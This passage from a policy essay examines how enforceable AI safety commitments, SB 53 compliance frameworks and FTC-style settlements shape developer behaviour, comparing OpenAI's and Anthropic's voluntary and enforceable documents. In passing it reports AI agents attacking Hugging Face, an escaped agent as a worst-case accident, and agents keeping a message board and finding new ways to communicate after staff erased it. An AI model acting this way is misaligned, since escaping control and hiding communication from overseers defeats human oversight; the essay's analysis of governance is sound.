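The individual indicators are more useful to a negotiator than the totals. All 16 companies had published information about what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only Anthropic had documented a program for detecting insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their tests covered every risk on the White House's list, or that they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. At the end of 2024, binding terms on the last three subjects would have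 required more than most companies could show they were doing.

California has since made part of the baseline compulsory. SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, but developers mostly decide what their frameworks contain. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini. A settlement in which a developer promises to follow its own framework would therefore repeat the law, unless it also raised the penalty, appointed a monitor or stopped the developer from weakening the framework later.

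The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses to comply with the law. The framework commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of their safety reports gave any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law.

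These alleged breaches differ in how much they matter for safety. OpenAI evaluated the models' hacking ability under its older Preparedness Framework and gave Astra that framework's highest rating, "critical", so the missing tier for hacking may be little more than missing paperwork. The alleged breach concerning loss of control is more serious, because the older framework includes no assessment of that risk and the attack on Hugging Face was an example of it.

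An enforcement action might not fix the underlying problem, because OpenAI could respond by adding four numbers to its next safety report without improving the tests behind them. Three violations would cost at most $3 million, less than 1% of the $380 million that releasing a model four weeks early might earn.

Technology leaders signed another accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, which Ruberry describes as self-regulatory. It can be judged by the standards Wang and colleagues recommend in criticizing the 2023 commitments. They recommend that each commitment name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments to fit the companies that sign them and to include public reports that outsiders can verify. Copying an accord without these features into a consent order would mainly add a penalty for breaking promises that are easy to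 keep.

The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception. A company that signs a voluntary accord and ignores it therefore takes on some legal risk, which it can reduce by promising less.

### Whether enforceable promises shrink

The Frontier Governance Framework is a good test of that worry because OpenAI kept its voluntary framework alongside it. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents and called the enforceable one "watered-down". The table follows that comparison, except for the last row, which comes from the Midas Project's criticism.

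| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (enforceable under SB 53) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models that reach "critical" capabilities | OpenAI stops further development | No such promise |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges risks and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group | No such role for the group |
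| Models in internal use | The framework applies | The framework applies mostly to released models |
| Loss of control | No assessment | A risk tier for each model |

OpenAI had a motive to promise California less. Critics had accused it of breaking SB 53 with the February release of GPT-5.3-Codex, when the Preparedness Framework was its main published policy. The narrower document came out in May. But OpenAI also needed a framework for the EU's code of practice, and it says the new document explains how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements. A document written for that purpose would naturally leave out anything the law doesn't require.

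Anthropic did much the same thing a few months earlier. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework that defines tiers of risk but, according to Gallagher, attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its fuller Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Two leading developers have now given the state a weaker document than the one they show the public. This is reasonable evidence that companies writing their own commitments promise less when those commitments are enforceable.

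The last row of the table complicates the claim, because the enforceable framework covers loss of control and the voluntary one doesn't. The EU's code names loss of control as a risk that developers must assess. OpenAI seems to have trimmed its commitments only where the rules left them open. If so, an authority can prevent some of the trimming by writing the terms itself. It could start from the developer's voluntary framework as it stood on a fixed date and ask the company to justify each promise it wants to remove.

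Developers also weaken voluntary commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but his account suggests that a strict rule can distort the measurements that trigger it. A legal penalty would add to the pressure, so an outsider should make the measurements, or at least repeat them.

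OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a review at least once a year, but by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated it for 17 months. OpenAI also left the safeguards for "critical" models to a later update, and had not completed that update when it rated Astra "critical". The framework still had some effect, since OpenAI paused part of its training and testing as Astra approached the threshold. A settlement that made only the narrower document binding would leave OpenAI free to drop the promise that led to that pause.

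### What happens at competitors

A strict settlement with one developer could push customers toward less careful ones. Suppose the settlement halves the risk from each use of the developer's models, and a fifth of that use moves to a competitor. Total risk still falls if the competitor's models are less than three times as risky as the developer's were before the settlement. Some loss of customers is therefore tolerable for everyday harms.

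The calculation is less reassuring for the worst accidents, because a single escaped agent can cause one however many customers the developer has. A competitor that sees a chance to take the lead may also rush its own tests. Competition already affects what developers will promise. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the company's retreat from its pause commitment by saying it couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

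Settlements can also raise standards at companies that never signed them. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that the FTC's privacy orders had come to work like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. Although almost none of the cases had produced a court ruling, privacy lawyers studied the settlements to predict what the FTC would object to next and advised other clients accordingly. The agency began by holding companies to their own privacy policies and gradually came to expect certain practices from all of them.

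This is better evidence of what lawyers advise than of what companies do. Google, Twitter and Facebook had expert lawyers and still paid penalties for alleged breaches of FTC orders against them. The FTC also developed its standards over more than 15 years and many cases. The first strict settlement with an AI developer would have to influence competitors without that history.

AI developers copy one another, but they can copy weak practices as easily as strong ones. By the end of 2025, a dozen companies had safety frameworks broadly like Anthropic's. Later, OpenAI, like Anthropic before it, began keeping a thin document to comply with the law and a fuller one for the public. Nobody has shown that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, but other developers can now cite both companies as precedents. If a thin compliance document is enough to satisfy the first settlement, the next developer's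 lawyers will probably offer the same.

Most of the industry joined the tobacco settlement, and states passed laws requiring manufacturers that stayed out to set aside money for future claims, so that they would not gain a large cost advantage. An attorney general can't impose such a requirement on AI developers without new legislation. The closest substitutes are settling with several developers at once or using a clause like Meta's, which tightens the terms when competitors accept equivalent ones.

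### Signs of real change

Krawiec's argument is a reason to look for changes that are too expensive to fake. A new policy document costs a developer almost nothing, while a four-week delay could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Some expensive changes are visible from outside the company or easy for a monitor to confirm, but a developer can make each of them look better than it is.

- **Delayed releases.** A delay suggests that someone gave up revenue for safety, unless the model was late anyway or the developer had announced an unrealistic date. The monitor should record the planned date before testing begins, and then check what the developer did with the extra time.
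- **Stopped training runs.** Stopping a large run leaves expensive computers idle, but a developer can stop a run that was already failing or move the computers to a similar model. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, 2026, ten days after it had announced new safeguards and steps to slow training. The length of a pause matters less than whether the safeguards were working before the restart.
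- **Staff and budget.** A developer can enlarge its safety team by giving existing engineers new titles. Even real growth can fall behind, since a team that doubles while the company runs ten times as many agents has a fifth as many people per agent. Departures are ambiguous too. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced he was leaving days before the attack on Hugging Face, but people change jobs for many reasons.
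- **Incidents that staff find first.** A rising count can mean better detection or more failures, and a falling one can mean that nobody is looking. The share that staff find before any outsider does is more informative, provided that someone acts on what they find. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in May 2026 but missed its significance, and later erased it by accident. The agents found another way to communicate within days.
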